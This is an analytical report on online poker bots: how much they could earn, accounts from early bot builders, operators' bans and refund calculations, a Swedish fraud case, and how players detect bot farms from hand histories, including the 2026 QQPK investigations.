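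Those ratios imply that bots at every table in New Jersey would together win between $250,000 and $500,000 a month. In Ontario, they would win C$6 million to C$12 million a year. The estimate is crude, partly because poker revenue includes tournament fees, but it is good enough to show that no one could win hundreds of millions of dollars in either market. Offshore sites and private club apps would add to the total.

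Traffic figures point to similar limits. PokerInfluencers put PokerStars at about 2,000 to 2,300 cash-game players at a time in 2025, third in the world behind GGPoker and WPT Global. If each person played one table and every table had six players, they would fill 330 to 380 tables across all stakes and types of poker. Many people play several tables at once, so the real number is higher. Even so, ten accounts like the one in the worked month would need 60 seats at the same stake for ten hours a day.

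On smaller sites the owner has even less choice of hours. PokerInfluencers' *ACR Poker Review* reports that the site's fast-fold pools, where a player who folds moves straight to a new table, have more than 100 connections at each of three stakes, up to $1/$2, during the American evening. The pools shrink considerably at other times. A bot could play through the night, but it would face fewer people, and probably fewer weak players.

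High-stakes games are the scarcest. In the data from 2009–10, only 8% of the individual results came from tables with a $10 big blind. PokerStars' regular hold'em games go up to $25/$50, and bigger games run only occasionally, according to Poker Rift's *pokerstars review*. PokerInfluencers reports that even mid-stakes games can be hard to find there at quiet hours. 888poker has brought back tables up to $25/$50, with rake capped at $5 a hand, according to GetWPT's *High-Stakes Cash Games With $5 Capped Rake Return to 888poker*.

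The month in the worked example would earn $281,250 at $25/$50. But the bot would need six tables at that stake for ten hours a day, each with players weak enough to lose that much. A $25/$50 table may well run only when one such player sits down, and then several professionals compete for the remaining seats.

### Why each additional bot earns less

In an invented six-seat game at $0.50/$1, each weak player loses 29 big blinds per 100 hands before rake, and equally skilled players divide those losses. Everyone pays 9.5 bb/100 in rake:

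| Weak players | Skilled players | Each skilled player before rake (bb/100) | Each skilled player after rake (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 29.0 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 14.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.8 | −3.7 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | −9.5 |

With two weak players at the table, a bot makes the 5 bb/100 used in the worked month. If another bot replaces one of the weak players, all five skilled players lose money, although 40% rakeback would bring them to about break-even. The bots play as well as before, but there is less money to win and more of them sharing it.

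A bot that replaces an equally good professional doesn't reduce anyone's return. Bots also have some room to expand, because a professional has to earn a living and will probably leave a game that pays 1 bb/100, while a bot's owner may accept that. But weak players have limited budgets. In the study of recorded hands, accounts that played fewer than 100 hands in the second six months lost almost 80 bb/100, whereas the rest lost less than 5. Potter van Loon and colleagues attribute the gap partly to players quitting as their losses mount. If bots win a recreational player's deposit faster, that player may play on fewer evenings.

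### Whether small games add up

A bot's owner can play thousands of small games at once, which a person playing by hand can't. The total might be large even if each game pays little.

If one bot had sat at every recorded table in 2009–10 and won 5 bb/100 after rake, the bots would have made about $3.1 million over the year at the $10 tables and $3.9 million at the $2 tables. They would have made only about $400,000 at the $0.25 tables, even though those tables dealt five times as many hands as the $10 tables. Heavy rake in the smallest games also makes a win rate of 5 bb/100 harder to reach.

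Potter van Loon and colleagues cite an estimate that online poker operators worldwide kept about €2.8 billion in 2013. If a bot wins a tenth to a fifth of what the operator keeps at its table, one bot at every table in the world would have won roughly €300 million to €600 million that year. An owner with a bot at one table in a hundred would have won €3 million to €6 million, before costs. That is enough to make a small group rich, which explains why they would go to the trouble, but it would be a modest business by the standards of large technology companies.

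The cost of running accounts matters most in the smallest games. A hundred accounts at $0.05/$0.10 could together win $56,250 a month, the same as one account at $5/$10. But the owner would need 600 seats at a time, probably on several sites, and would have to make each account look like it belonged to a different person.

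## Bots of the 2000s, as their builders and opponents described them

People were running much weaker bots in small real-money games more than a decade before Libratus. *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling* (Dance, 2011) reports that Tuomas Sandholm, who later helped build Libratus, still thought in 2011 that the best programs could rival good players but not the best players. Most of the evidence about what the early bots earned comes from the people who built them, sold them or played against them.

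### WinHoldEm and the alarm of 2004

Ray Bornert, a programmer in Atlanta who had worked on online casino software, began selling his bot WinHoldEm in February 2004. Kushner (2005), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You’re a Bot*, described it as the first commercial software that played poker by itself. Customers could pay $25 for a program that analysed hands, or $200 for a year of the full version, which also played the hands and let several users at one table see each other's cards. Sharing cards is collusion, which can make money even if the bot plays badly.

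WinHoldEm read the cards and chips from the screen and ran them through a series of yes-or-no formulas. Most buyers supplied their own formulas, which they took from poker manuals or swapped on a forum, so how well the bot played depended on the customer.

Bornert offered little evidence of profit. In an overnight test in 2003, the bot won $30. According to a September 2004 MSNBC article, he said it had increased its bankroll by 35% over 7,000 hands that January. That percentage can't be converted to a win rate without the stakes or the size of the bankroll, and luck could explain the entire gain over so few hands.

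The same article reported growing alarm among players. Gautam Rao, a Canadian professional, calculated that a bot playing two tables at each of 25 sites could make $1,000 an hour at $10/$20. His figure assumes a profit of $20 an hour at every table, in a mid-stakes game that no known bot had beaten. Darse Billings, who designed poker programs at the University of Alberta, thought people had probably released bots in secret but doubted that many were any good. He expected failed builders to add money to the games through their losses. By 2011 Billings had run data analysis at the poker site Full Tilt and was advising it and PokerStars. He told Dance that more than 90% of bots lost money. His work put him in a good position to know, although he could count only the bots he knew about.

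Kushner reported that sites began scanning for WinHoldEm within weeks of its release and threw users out before they could withdraw their money. Bornert wouldn't say how many customers he had, only that he made a living selling the program. Princeton CITP's *Online Poker and Unenforceable Rules*, a blog post responding to the MSNBC article, argued that skilled bots were probably still uncommon but that sites had no real way to enforce a ban.

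### How a rule-based bot chose an action

Matt Mazur, a programmer who had made good money playing online, described his bot in about 20 blog posts, starting in June 2009. His first attempt played at tables of eight or nine people with a small stack of chips, so it made most of its decisions before the first shared cards were dealt. It lost more than $1,300 over about 49,000 hands, Mazur wrote in *How to Calculate Your Equity vs Every Other Hole Card Combination*.

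He then built a bot for two-player sit-and-gos, which are small tournaments that start as soon as enough players have registered. In the $11 games, each player paid an extra 50 cents to PokerStars, and the winner received $22.

Before the shared cards, the bot reduced each situation to its own two cards and three other facts:

- the smaller of the two stacks, measured in big blinds and sorted into one of six bands
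- who had called or raised so far, ignoring the size of the raises
- the opponent's style, such as "loose aggressive" or "call station" (someone who calls too often)

Mazur filled in a chart by hand for each combination, with instructions for different starting hands. *Burning Bridges and Getting Banned From Full Tilt Poker* gives the example of a bot with 2,100 chips against a call station with 900, when the big blind is 50. Neither player can lose more than 900 chips, so the stack counts as 18 big blinds. If the bot acts first with a king and a five of different suits, it uses a random number to choose between raising, with an 80% chance, and calling, with a 20% chance. Charts like this covered about 90% of the decisions before the shared cards were dealt. Mazur wrote special rules for the rest, such as how to play against someone who bets everything on every hand.

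The bot also estimated which hands the opponent might hold, based on their actions in that game and any earlier ones. It used this estimate to calculate its chance of winning and the average return from each action. For example, suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the opponent bets their last 50, and the bot has a 30% chance of winning. Calling earns 0.3 × 150 − 0.7 × 50 = 10 chips on average, so the bot should call.

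Mazur (2009) compared the result to an intermediate player. For a time he used SAGE, a set of near-equilibrium rules for certain decisions before the shared cards are dealt, but he advised other builders against using it because he thought exploitative play would win more.

### What Mazur's bot won

Mazur, in *Experimenting with a Neural Network-based Poker Bot*, published results for the bot's last three months, divided by stack size:

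| Smaller stack (big blinds) | Hands | Win rate (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 21,479 | 31 |
| 35–50 | 12,279 | 14 |
| 22–35 | 11,615 | 4 |
| 15–22 | 5,688 | 5 |
| 10–15 | 6,609 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 5,076 | 3 |

Together these come to about 15 bb/100 over 62,746 hands, the same rate at which Libratus beat four specialists in 2017. Mazur's bot would have had no chance against those specialists, but it matched Libratus's rate because it was playing strangers in games that cost a few dollars to enter. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Mazur's counts tournament chips and leaves out the entry fee. Most of the bot's winnings came with deep stacks, probably because inexperienced players then have more decisions to get wrong.

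The bot made a modest profit of $480 over 500 games in September 2008, its last full month, according to an Italian article that Mazur reposted in translation. If these were all $11 games, the bot made 96 cents a game, or about 9% of its entry fees, and won about 57% of the time. A player needs to win 52.3% of these games to cover the site's fee. Luck alone can move the result by almost $500 in either direction over 500 games, so the profit could have been mostly luck.

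Mazur told PokerStars that he had never expected the bot to earn more than he did by playing himself. Before building it, he had made a good income using another program, PokerShark, which recorded the results of every two-player sit-and-go on the site. When someone with a poor enough record registered for a game, PokerShark entered Mazur against them. The program contained no poker strategy. He wrote that the money came easily, though playing only terrible opponents made him a worse player.

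PokerStars closed Mazur's account on 2 October 2008 and seized the balance, saying it would use the money to compensate victims of cheating, according to emails he published in *How do you measure a poker bot’s success?*. He had been running bots for 23 months by then, including the months when the first one was losing money. The second became profitable only shortly before the ban.

Mazur never learned how his bot was detected. His best guess was the volume of play, because the bot played 40 to 50 games a day and he had usually played 10 to 15. Once, part of his software crashed and the bot sat idle through more than 20 games in a row without consequence. He had also worked on making the bot look human, but later thought most of that work had been unnecessary.

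### Other builders' returns

Mike Izbicki ran a bot called PokerPirate on the site Royal Vegas Poker in 2005 and 2006. He first tested it in more than 5,000 one-table tournaments, and no version made a profit. Each tournament cost $1 to enter, of which the site kept 25 cents. Izbicki calculated in *PokerPirate* that the bot would have returned about 10% in the last 1,000 of these games if the fee had been 10% of the prize money instead of 33%. At the fee he paid, the same play implies a loss of about 9%. He then moved up to $5 games with a 50-cent fee and made about 10% over the next 2,000.

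An anonymous builder reported a better result in a comment on Mazur's blog. This person had spent four or five weeks of evenings and weekends writing rules for cheap 18-player tournaments on PokerStars, where the play was poor. They reported a return of about 35% after fees and said they were banned after six weeks.

| Builder | Cost of each game | Games | Return after fees | Approximate profit | How it ended |
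|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur | $11.50 | 500 in the last full month | 8% | $480 | PokerStars closed the account and seized the balance |
| Izbicki | $5.50 | 2,000 | 10% | $1,100 | He stopped after recovering about $1,000 in costs |
| Anonymous | $1.75 and $3.40 | 6,000–7,000 | 35% | $3,700–$8,300 | PokerStars closed the account a day after a withdrawal |

The profits in the last two rows are estimates based on the number of games, the cost and the return. The anonymous builder probably made the most, despite putting in only a few weeks' work and using the bot in the cheapest games of the three. They also kept nearly all the profit because they happened to withdraw their money the day before the ban.

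Nobody audited these figures, and they come from an unusual group of people. Mazur wrote after his ban, and Izbicki wrote after he had stopped, partly because he had come to think online gambling was bad for society. Someone whose bot was still making money had good reason not to write about it. A builder known as Matr0x did talk to TechRadar, in an article that The Feedster reposted as *How to profit from online poker bots*. He said he worked in a group of five that kept its bots private, but the article gives no earnings. These accounts are decent evidence of what one hobbyist could make in small games, but very weak evidence of what the most successful groups made.

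### Selling bots and banning their users

Shanky Technologies sold a rule-based bot for $129 a year and let customers write their own playing profiles. Its co-founder, who used the false name Brian Jetter, told Dance that the company had sold 5,000 copies since early 2008. If each buyer paid for one year, sales would total about $645,000.

Michael Bowling, who led the poker research group at the University of Alberta, doubted that such bots were any good, since anyone with a winning program would surely use it instead of selling it. Jetter more or less agreed, saying that his bot could beat low stakes but not high ones, and that "I make a heck of a lot more money selling picks and shovels" than digging for gold (Henn, 2011, *Poker bots invade the virtual casino*).

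In October 2010 Full Tilt cracked down on Shanky's customers. Jetter said the site had banned more than 400 of them and seized over $50,000, which he called a conservative estimate. That averages about $125 each, roughly the price of a year's licence. The small balances suggest the typical customer wasn't winning much, though customers who withdrew often would also have had small balances.

Jetter also claimed that banning these bots cost Full Tilt at least $70,000 a month in revenue, or about $175 per banned customer, and that some other sites knowingly ignored bots. He had an obvious interest in making bans look expensive, but if he was even roughly right, a typical customer's bot earned the site more each month than it had in its account. Such a bot might make its owner more from bonuses and rakeback than from the other players.

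Enforcement had been less consistent a few years earlier. In February 2007 a player sent Full Tilt an analysis of more than 300,000 hands at $1/$2, in which four accounts had nearly identical statistics and never played each other. Full Tilt locked the accounts in April and then let them back in, according to *Poker bot vs. gold farmers* (2007), a blog post from that May.

### The PokerStars cases of 2010

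PokerStars compensated players in two unrelated cases in 2010, only one of which involved bots. In the larger case, a ring of people based in China had colluded by going easy on one another in sit-and-gos where half the players double their money. Poker News Daily's *PokerStars Responds To Chinese Collusion Ring Scandal* (2010) reports that PokerStars closed 38 accounts and paid out $2.1 million, more than four times PokerStars' own figure of $494,000 for the ring's net profit.

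The bots played in ordinary cash games, with blinds from $0.25/$0.50 to $1/$2. In July 2010 players noticed that several accounts had almost the same statistics and moved between stakes at about the same time. Dance reported that PokerStars closed ten accounts and returned more than $57,000 to players. BBC's *Can the world of online poker chase out the cheats?* mentions an $80,000 refund over bots, which may or may not concern the same case.

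The ten accounts played about 8 million hands and won $57,000, according to The Royal Flush Club's *Robots playing at Poker Stars* (2010). The source is a post on an affiliate blog, so the hand count is uncertain. If that count is right, the bots won 71 cents per 100 hands, or 1.4 bb/100 at their lowest stakes and less than 0.4 bb/100 at their highest. Mazur's bot had beaten its opponents by far more, but these bots' winnings were after rake, and they played enough hands for a tiny edge to add up.

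The ten accounts probably paid much more in rake than they won. In recorded hands from 2009–10, players at even lower stakes, with a $0.25 big blind, paid an average of $2.35 per 100 hands. At that rate, the accounts would have paid nearly $190,000. Getting a quarter of it back would have added $47,000 to their profit.

The bots also had an obvious weakness. *Poker Bot Cheating Ring Uncovered at PokerStars!* (Marcus, 2010) recounted that, in one common situation, they always bet after the first three shared cards and then folded to any raise unless they had already bet everything. In the TechRadar article, a player called Trebek found three bots with a similar habit on another site and spent a night raising them, winning hand after hand until the owner noticed and took over. A professional would have found such a flaw in an evening, but few low-stakes players studied their opponents that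 closely, so a bot could make money for months despite it.

Even the number of hands, an average of about 800,000 in total for each of the ten accounts, was one a human could play. A former professional who writes as chisness played 990,000 hands in December 2009, usually at more than 20 tables at once, partly because sites' loyalty programmes rewarded volume. One such account might have passed for a hard-working regular, but ten that made the same bets and changed stakes together were much easier to spot.

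## Bans and refunds announced by the large poker sites

For most of the 2010s, operators rarely published figures on the bots they caught. In *Show us your stats* (2019), the head of poker at Microgaming, a software company that ran the MPN poker network, explained that no site catches every cheat, and that operators expected players to focus on the failures and ignore the successes.

In April 2019, partypoker announced that it had closed 277 bot accounts and redistributed $735,000 to its players, according to Payment Expert's *Firm but fair partypoker terminates 277 bot accounts* (2019). In May, Americas Cardroom, now called ACR Poker, announced that it had banned 29 accounts and refunded $658,000. *Online Poker Cardroom Logo*, a reposted news article that quotes this announcement, also credits Americas Cardroom with 277 closures and nearly $735,000 in refunds in April. Those are partypoker's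 figures, so the attribution is probably a mistake.

888poker (2024) reported that it had blocked 161 accounts in 2023 for using bots or real-time assistance (RTA), and had recovered $362,893 for 4,068 players. In January 2026, the professional player Martin Zamani exposed a bot farm in a social media post that drew over 724,000 views. Within hours, one operator banned 98 accounts and redistributed $156,446, according to European Business Magazine, which does not name the operator.

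The largest refund per account came from an older case at Svenska Spel, Sweden's state-owned operator. The company froze 14 accounts and reported them to the police, according to Card Player's *Svenska Spel Suspends 14 Online Poker Accounts*. Card Player's *Swedish Court Overturns Poker Bot Convictions* reports that more than 25,000 players eventually got back about $450,000, an average of $18 each.

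| Operator | Date | Accounts closed or frozen | Refunded | Refund per account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svenska Spel | From 2013 | 14 | about $450,000 | about $32,000 | Card Player |
| MPN | January 2016 to August 2019 | Not published | €1,090,421 | Unknown | *Show us your stats* |
| partypoker | April 2019 | 277 | $735,000 | about $2,650 | Payment Expert |
| Americas Cardroom | May 2019 | 29 | $658,000 | about $22,700 | *Online Poker Cardroom Logo* |
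| 888poker | 2023 | 161 | $362,893 | about $2,250 | 888poker |
| Unnamed operator | January 2026 | 98 | $156,446 | about $1,600 | European Business Magazine |

According to *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters*, GGPoker closed another 31 accounts in March 2025 with help from GTO Wizard. The closures were apparently for real-time assistance, not bots.

The refund per account varies twentyfold. Some of that gap may reflect how much the bots won, but operators also calculate refunds differently.

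### How operators work out a refund

Players who lose money to a bot usually lose more in total than the bot's net profit. For example, a bot that wins $400 from Carla and $200 from Dev but loses $500 to Elsa has made $100, ignoring rake. The operator needs $600 to compensate Carla and Dev in full, and it is unlikely to ask Elsa to return her $500. If it shares out only the bot's $100 profit in proportion to their losses, Carla gets $67 and Dev gets $33.

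An operator that compensates losers in full can therefore pay out far more than the cheats made, as PokerStars did in 2010 when it paid more than four times what the Chinese collusion ring had made. Michael Josem, a security manager at PokerStars, told Dance that the site confiscated bots' winnings and would compensate players "when appropriate". PokerStars sometimes added its own money to the confiscated balances, but it did not tell players how it calculated their shares.

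Americas Cardroom was more open about its method. On 27 April 2019, after a vote, the site released a Bot Reimbursement Policy and published the names of eight disabled accounts, along with the players who had received refunds and the amounts, according to ACR Rep (2019), in *Important annoucnement from WPN*. WPN is the Winning Poker Network, to which the site belongs. The policy limits refunds to $25,000 for each offending account. In cash games, the network starts with what a player lost to the bot, minus what the player won from it, and scales this down if the bot won more than the limit:

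refund = player's net loss × 25,000 ÷ bot's total winnings

A player who lost $100 to a bot gets $25 back if the bot won $100,000, and the full $100 if it won less than $25,000.

In tournaments, the network removes the bot from the results and moves each prizewinner who finished below it up one place. Suppose a tournament pays $1,000, $600, $400 and $250, and a bot finishes second. The third-place player receives another $200 and the fourth-place player another $150. The winner and any players the bot knocked out before the prizes began get nothing extra. As the article describes the rule, nobody receives the remaining $250 of the bot's $600 prize. The network then applies the same $25,000 limit, which may reduce these refunds.

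According to European Business Magazine, the operator in the 2026 case reconstructed the recorded hands and calculated the expected losses that the bots had caused. An expected loss presumably leaves out some of the luck, so someone who played badly against a bot but won by luck could receive money, whereas Americas Cardroom would pay that person nothing.

According to Poker Academy's *WPT Global poker bot controversy*, a WPT Global representative said that refunds usually took three months or more, and the site did not reimburse a player who had reported bots there.

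### Small refunds and large winnings

The average refund per account was about $2,250 at 888poker and about $1,600 in the 2026 case. The accounts probably earned more than that over their lifetimes, since such small sums would hardly justify the work of running a bot. An operator can seize only the money still in an account, so refunds are limited to that amount unless the operator adds its own money.

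A small average refund is consistent both with bots that won for a long time before they were banned and with bots that were banned before they won anything. If the account that makes $5,625 a month at six $0.50/$1 tables keeps $100 on each table, and its owner withdraws everything else once a week, it holds about $1,250 on an average day, made up of the $600 on the tables and half of a week's winnings. An operator that bans the account after a year seizes about $1,250, and the owner keeps more than $66,000. An operator that bans a different bot on its first day, before it has won anything, might also seize $1,250, all of it the owner's deposit.

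Americas Cardroom's list of banned accounts is better evidence about profit because it recorded what the accounts had won, not only what the site refunded. By 14 May 2019, it included 41 accounts. Of these, 33 had each won at least $25,000, more than ten times the average refund at 888poker. Another six had each won at least $10,000 but less than $25,000, and two had each won less than $10,000. Together, the 41 accounts had won at least $885,000.

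These amounts may overstate profit. If the network counted tournament prizes without subtracting the cost of entering tournaments the bots lost, some accounts made much less than $25,000. The 41 accounts were also probably not typical of all the bots on the site. Bots that win a lot are more likely to attract complaints, and the site was under pressure from Joe Ingram, a podcaster who had made numerous videos about bots and collusion there.

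Counting by account may also hide how much each group made. Thirty-one of the 41 accounts came from Latvia, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, so a few groups may have owned many of them. Winning $30,000 might be a poor return for the owner of one account, but an owner who wrote one program and ran it on ten such accounts would make $300,000. In 2015, players who suspected a ring of bots in PokerStars' pot-limit Omaha games, where each player gets four private cards, estimated that it had won about $1.5 million.

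Refunds can also come in bursts. MPN refunded €1.09 million over 44 months, but the monthly total was below about €10,000 in half of them. In August 2018 it refunded €318,784, or 29% of the total, after catching a large bot ring with help from player reports. The figures appear to include refunds for other forms of cheating, so bots account for less than the total.

Microgaming's head of poker thought that a large seizure usually meant the operator had been behind on detection for some time. Cheats who feel safe let money build up in their accounts, while those who expect a ban deposit as little as they can and withdraw quickly. Better detection could therefore reduce refunds even if the number of bots stayed the same. According to *Show us your stats*, Microgaming's undercover investigations found that cheats had started advising one another to avoid MPN, though the company had an obvious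 interest in reporting this.

888poker's refunds also seem to have fallen in 2023. Gaming Intelligence (2022) reported almost $300,000 in refunds since the start of 2021, including $80,858 in the first months of 2022, which leaves about $220,000 for 2021. The total had passed $1.2 million by the end of 2023, which implies about $620,000 in 2022 and a fall of roughly 40% in 2023. 888poker presented the 2023 figure as continued progress. The fall could mean that fewer bots were playing, or that their owners were withdrawing money sooner or avoiding detection more often.

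These figures cover only the accounts that operators caught. Undetected accounts might have earned less, since a bot that barely wins gives players little reason to complain, or much more, if the most careful groups were also the most skilled. The operators' totals therefore can't show that botting pays badly. Despite its uncertainties, Americas Cardroom's list is fairly good evidence that dozens of accounts on one mid-sized site won sums that would matter to an individual.

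### The Swedish prosecution

In the Svenska Spel case, the police seized the computers of the group behind the bot, which let them examine the group's business across several sites. The bot, named Maggie by its makers, had played on ten sites, nine of them outside Sweden. Ny Teknik's *Kass’ robot played home millions in poker* (2016) tells the story through Thomas Winkler, a computer forensics specialist who worked on the investigation. The five men in the group had set up a company with its own premises and apparently hoped to use the winnings to move into automated share trading.

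Investigators collected 35 terabytes of data. The group had encrypted its main computers, but Winkler broke the encryption on one of them. Its emails and other files showed profits in the millions, presumably in Swedish kronor. A million kronor was worth roughly $120,000 to $155,000 in those years. Winkler also found that the men had asked for legal advice on whether the scheme was a crime. They had also prepared a slide presentation to recruit people who would lend their names to poker accounts for a commission.

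The recruitment plan helps in interpreting operators' counts, because an account with a real person's name and documents looks like a separate customer even when one program makes every decision for it and many other accounts. The person lending the name also takes a commission from the winnings, so the bot's owner keeps less of each account's profit than someone who plays under their own name.

A district court convicted the five men of aggravated fraud in December 2014 and sentenced them to probation. Both sides appealed, and in 2016 the appeal court acquitted all five. It agreed that they had misled other players, but found that the prosecutors had not proved that the bot harmed those players, or benefited the defendants, in the way Swedish fraud law required.

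The bot's makers testified that it played worse than they did and that they had never managed to program all their skill into it. The program's source code was missing, so their claims were difficult to check in detail. On that evidence, the judges concluded that opponents' chances of winning were no lower than if the five men had chosen every action themselves.

The bot may therefore have made money despite the acquittal. The court's comparison also leaves out the number of hands, since the bot could have taken money from opponents the five men would never have had time to play. The defence would be much weaker for someone whose program clearly played better than they did.

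Another Swedish district court did send two men to prison over online poker fraud between 2007 and 2011. But members of their group had hacked operators' databases, according to Gaming Intelligence's *Swedish court jails two men in online poker fraud case*, so the case is weak evidence about the risk of running a bot that only plays the game.

The announcements by partypoker, Americas Cardroom and 888poker mention closed accounts and refunds but no criminal complaint or lawsuit. If a bot's owner is only banned, they lose the account and its balance but keep any money they have already withdrawn. They also keep the program, which they can run on another site or in an account under another person's name.

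### What operators gain from publishing

An operator that announces a ban reassures its customers and warns other cheats. In partypoker's 2019 announcement, Patrick Leonard, a professional on its team, told people that breaking the rules wasn't worth it. 888poker described itself as "at the very forefront of the industry" in the press release announcing its 2023 refunds.

But operators also have reasons to play down the problem. News that bots have won millions could scare away recreational players, and a site that closes a bot's account loses the rake it was paying. The iPoker network publicly denied that it ignored bots for the sake of their rake, according to GosuGamers' *iPoker releases additional statement to players regarding bot inquiries*.

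Neither motive proves that any particular figure is wrong, but an operator can choose which figures to publish, and the number of bans is particularly hard to interpret. Microgaming's head of poker gave the example of a site that locks 1,000 bot accounts in a month. If the site had 10,000 bots, it missed nine out of ten, but if it had only 900, it seized money from at least 100 innocent people.

MPN published rates that other networks could compare with their own. In an average month, it investigated 7.4% of its active real-money players and locked the accounts of 1.25%, apparently for all kinds of cheating. It also reported that its own tools and procedures, rather than player reports, had identified 98% of the bot accounts it locked.

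That last percentage covers only accounts that MPN had already caught, so it doesn't reflect how many bots MPN missed. If MPN had locked ten bots, all of which it found itself, and missed another ninety, the figure would have been 100%. The measure also counts a bot that won €50 the same as one that won €50,000. In August 2018, when player reports helped uncover the large ring, the figure was still 89%.

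When outsiders name suspected accounts, operators often accept only some of the accusations. In 2024 a player known as TylerRM alleged that a bot farm had won nearly $10 million on ACR Poker (Pokerrrr, 2024). The network's chief executive, Phil Nagy, replied that his security team had already reviewed all 368 accused accounts, cleared more than half, and closed many others before receiving the report. Either TylerRM had accused close to 200 innocent people, or the network had cleared some bots. Nagy did not say in his statement how much the remaining accounts had won.

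Chris Moneymaker, a former world champion who represented the site, then offered $100,000 and a job to the first person whose bot could play 5,000 hands there without being caught. That takes about 11 hours at six tables. An unclaimed prize would not show how much earlier bots had won, and players who wanted to know had to work it out from their own hand records.

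## What players found by analysing hand histories

Players look for bots by searching the hands they see on a poker site for groups of accounts that play too much alike to belong to different people. In 2007 a player showed Full Tilt that four accounts had nearly identical statistics, and others have since used the same idea on far larger collections of hands. In October 2026 an anonymous analyst used this approach to argue that bots had played more than 70% of the tournament hands in a three-month sample from one site.

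### How players compare accounts

Sites usually give players histories of only the hands they played. To study a whole site, players have to pool their records or use tracking software that collects hands from other tables. The files usually leave out how long each decision took, and they contain nothing about the device or internet connection a player used.

An analyst turns these files into a profile of each account, mostly made up of frequencies. The table below gives invented profiles for three accounts that have played 10,000 hands each. Its last column is the typical gap that luck alone would produce between two accounts running the same program:

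| Action | Times the situation arose | Account A | Account B | Account C | Typical gap from luck (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays a hand by choice | 10,000 | 24.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% | 0.6 |
| Raises before the shared cards | 10,000 | 18.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% | 0.5 |
| Re-raises another player's raise | 2,500 | 7.9% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 0.8 |
| Bets again after the first three shared cards | 1,000 | 62% | 60.5% | 71% | 2.2 |
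| Folds if an opponent raises that bet | 100 | 45% | 49% | 52% | 7.0 |

If a program takes an action with probability *p*, and each account has faced the situation *n* times, the typical gap is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Accounts A and B differ by less than the typical gap on every line, so one program could be playing both. Account C differs from A by four times the typical gap on two lines and is almost certainly using a different strategy. The last line is based on 100 examples, which are too few to tell the accounts apart.

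Two strangers can also have similar profiles. Many regulars learn from the same courses and charts. The figures are also related, since someone who plays more hands than average usually raises more too, so a match on five of them is weaker evidence than a match on five independent figures. Among thousands of accounts, a few pairs will match by chance. A cluster of forty matching accounts is much harder to explain by chance, particularly if they also match in rare situations that no course covers.

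Bet sizes can show a link between accounts in fewer hands. If an account raises to exactly 2.2 big blinds a hundred times in a row, analysts can look for other accounts that do the same. However, a person who always presses the same preset button in a poker app will produce the same record.

Analysts can also compare when accounts play. SEON, which sells fraud-detection software, says the bots it examined ran consistently from nine to five, Monday to Friday, mostly at stakes from $0.05/$0.10 to $1/$2. These hours suggest that employees were supervising the programs. Trebek, the player who spent a night raising three bots, first noticed them because they logged in together, sat at separate tables and played for hours without a break. According to TechRadar, they always bet the same amount and took a long time over even trivial decisions. He spotted these patterns without a database, but he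 was watching live and could see the delays, which hand histories usually leave out.

### The two investigations of QQPK

QQPK, also known as QQPoker, is a site aimed mostly at Asian markets, with a gaming licence from Anjouan in the Comoros. It has operated in Asia since late 2024 and returns up to 60% of players' fees as cashback, according to Card Player's *QQPK Poker Review for 2026*. This is an affiliate review, and it recommends QQPK for the softest online games in Asia.

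Members of the Two Plus Two poker forum examined about 4.18 million QQPK hand histories from 2 July to 2 October 2026 and flagged 2,587 accounts as suspicious. They said they were not claiming to have proof that the operator was involved, and asked for an independent security review. Mullan (2026) reports in *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* that QQPK then permanently banned 724 accounts for unauthorised automated play and serious violations of its terms. Patrickson calls this the site's "first sweep" and dates it two days before GGPoker's software ban, which makes it about 13 October.

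Three days after the bans, an analyst who posts as MTT (multi-table tournament) Database Review published a much larger estimate. The analyst had collected 3.78 million hand histories from three months of QQPK tournaments. These contained 24 million player-hands, counting each player in each hand separately, and the analyst attributed about 17.5 million of them to bots. The analyst estimated that there were around 12,000 bot accounts and published 11,469 account names so that others could check the work.

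The forum's collection of hands was therefore slightly larger than the analyst's, although its figure of 4.18 million looks much smaller than the analyst's 24 million. So having more data can't explain why the analyst flagged over four times as many accounts. Different criteria probably explain much of the difference, and the two collections may also have covered different games.

QQPK has not denied that bots played there. In an investigation report, it promised $300,000 in remediation and said that a fuller report on 17 October would repeat the analysis using its own server records. Mullan, writing on 20 October and relying largely on an article from the sports news site Deadspin, gives no results from the fuller report.

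The $300,000 is about $414 per banned account, or $26 per account the analyst named. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what the bots won, because QQPK may have based the total on the balances it seized, players' losses or what it was willing to spend.

### What the comparison with PokerStars shows

To test whether the filters had simply picked out ordinary people who happened to play alike, the analyst ran them on a PokerStars tournament database of similar size. No accounts matched, even after the analyst loosened the filters. Three accounts matched after the analyst loosened them much further, but those looked like ordinary recreational players.

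This is good evidence against the innocent explanation, because if the filters often flagged ordinary tournament players, they should have flagged some of the many people in the PokerStars data. Mullan adds that hundreds of the flagged QQPK accounts have names built on identical templates. This evidence doesn't depend on how the accounts played, and the shared templates would be an odd coincidence if the accounts were unrelated.

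The two sites' customers may differ in ways that affect the comparison, though. QQPK designed its app mainly for phones. If most of its players use the same few bet buttons, their bet sizes will look more alike than those of PokerStars players who type in amounts. An app that suggests names to new customers could also produce templates. Data from another phone-based site with similar tournaments would be a stronger test. Buttons and suggested names seem unlikely to explain all 11,469 matches, but they could account for some.

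The test also doesn't show that PokerStars had no bots. The analyst looked for a pattern found at QQPK, so the lack of matches means this kind of bot was probably missing from the PokerStars sample. If the QQPK program always raised to 2.2 big blinds, for example, filters based on that habit would find copies of it on any site but miss a program that raised to 2.5 big blinds or varied its bets at random. A better program run by a separate group might not have matched the filters on either site, in which case even 17.5 million hands would be too low an estimate for QQPK.

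### How large the QQPK operation was

The 12,000 accounts each played very little. Their 17.5 million hands average about 1,500 per account over three months, or 16 a day. The bot in the worked example, at six $0.50/$1 tables, played 112,500 hands in a single month. At that pace, 52 accounts would have played as many hands in three months as the 12,000 did. If each tournament table dealt 75 hands an hour around the clock, the bots would have filled only about 105 seats at a time.

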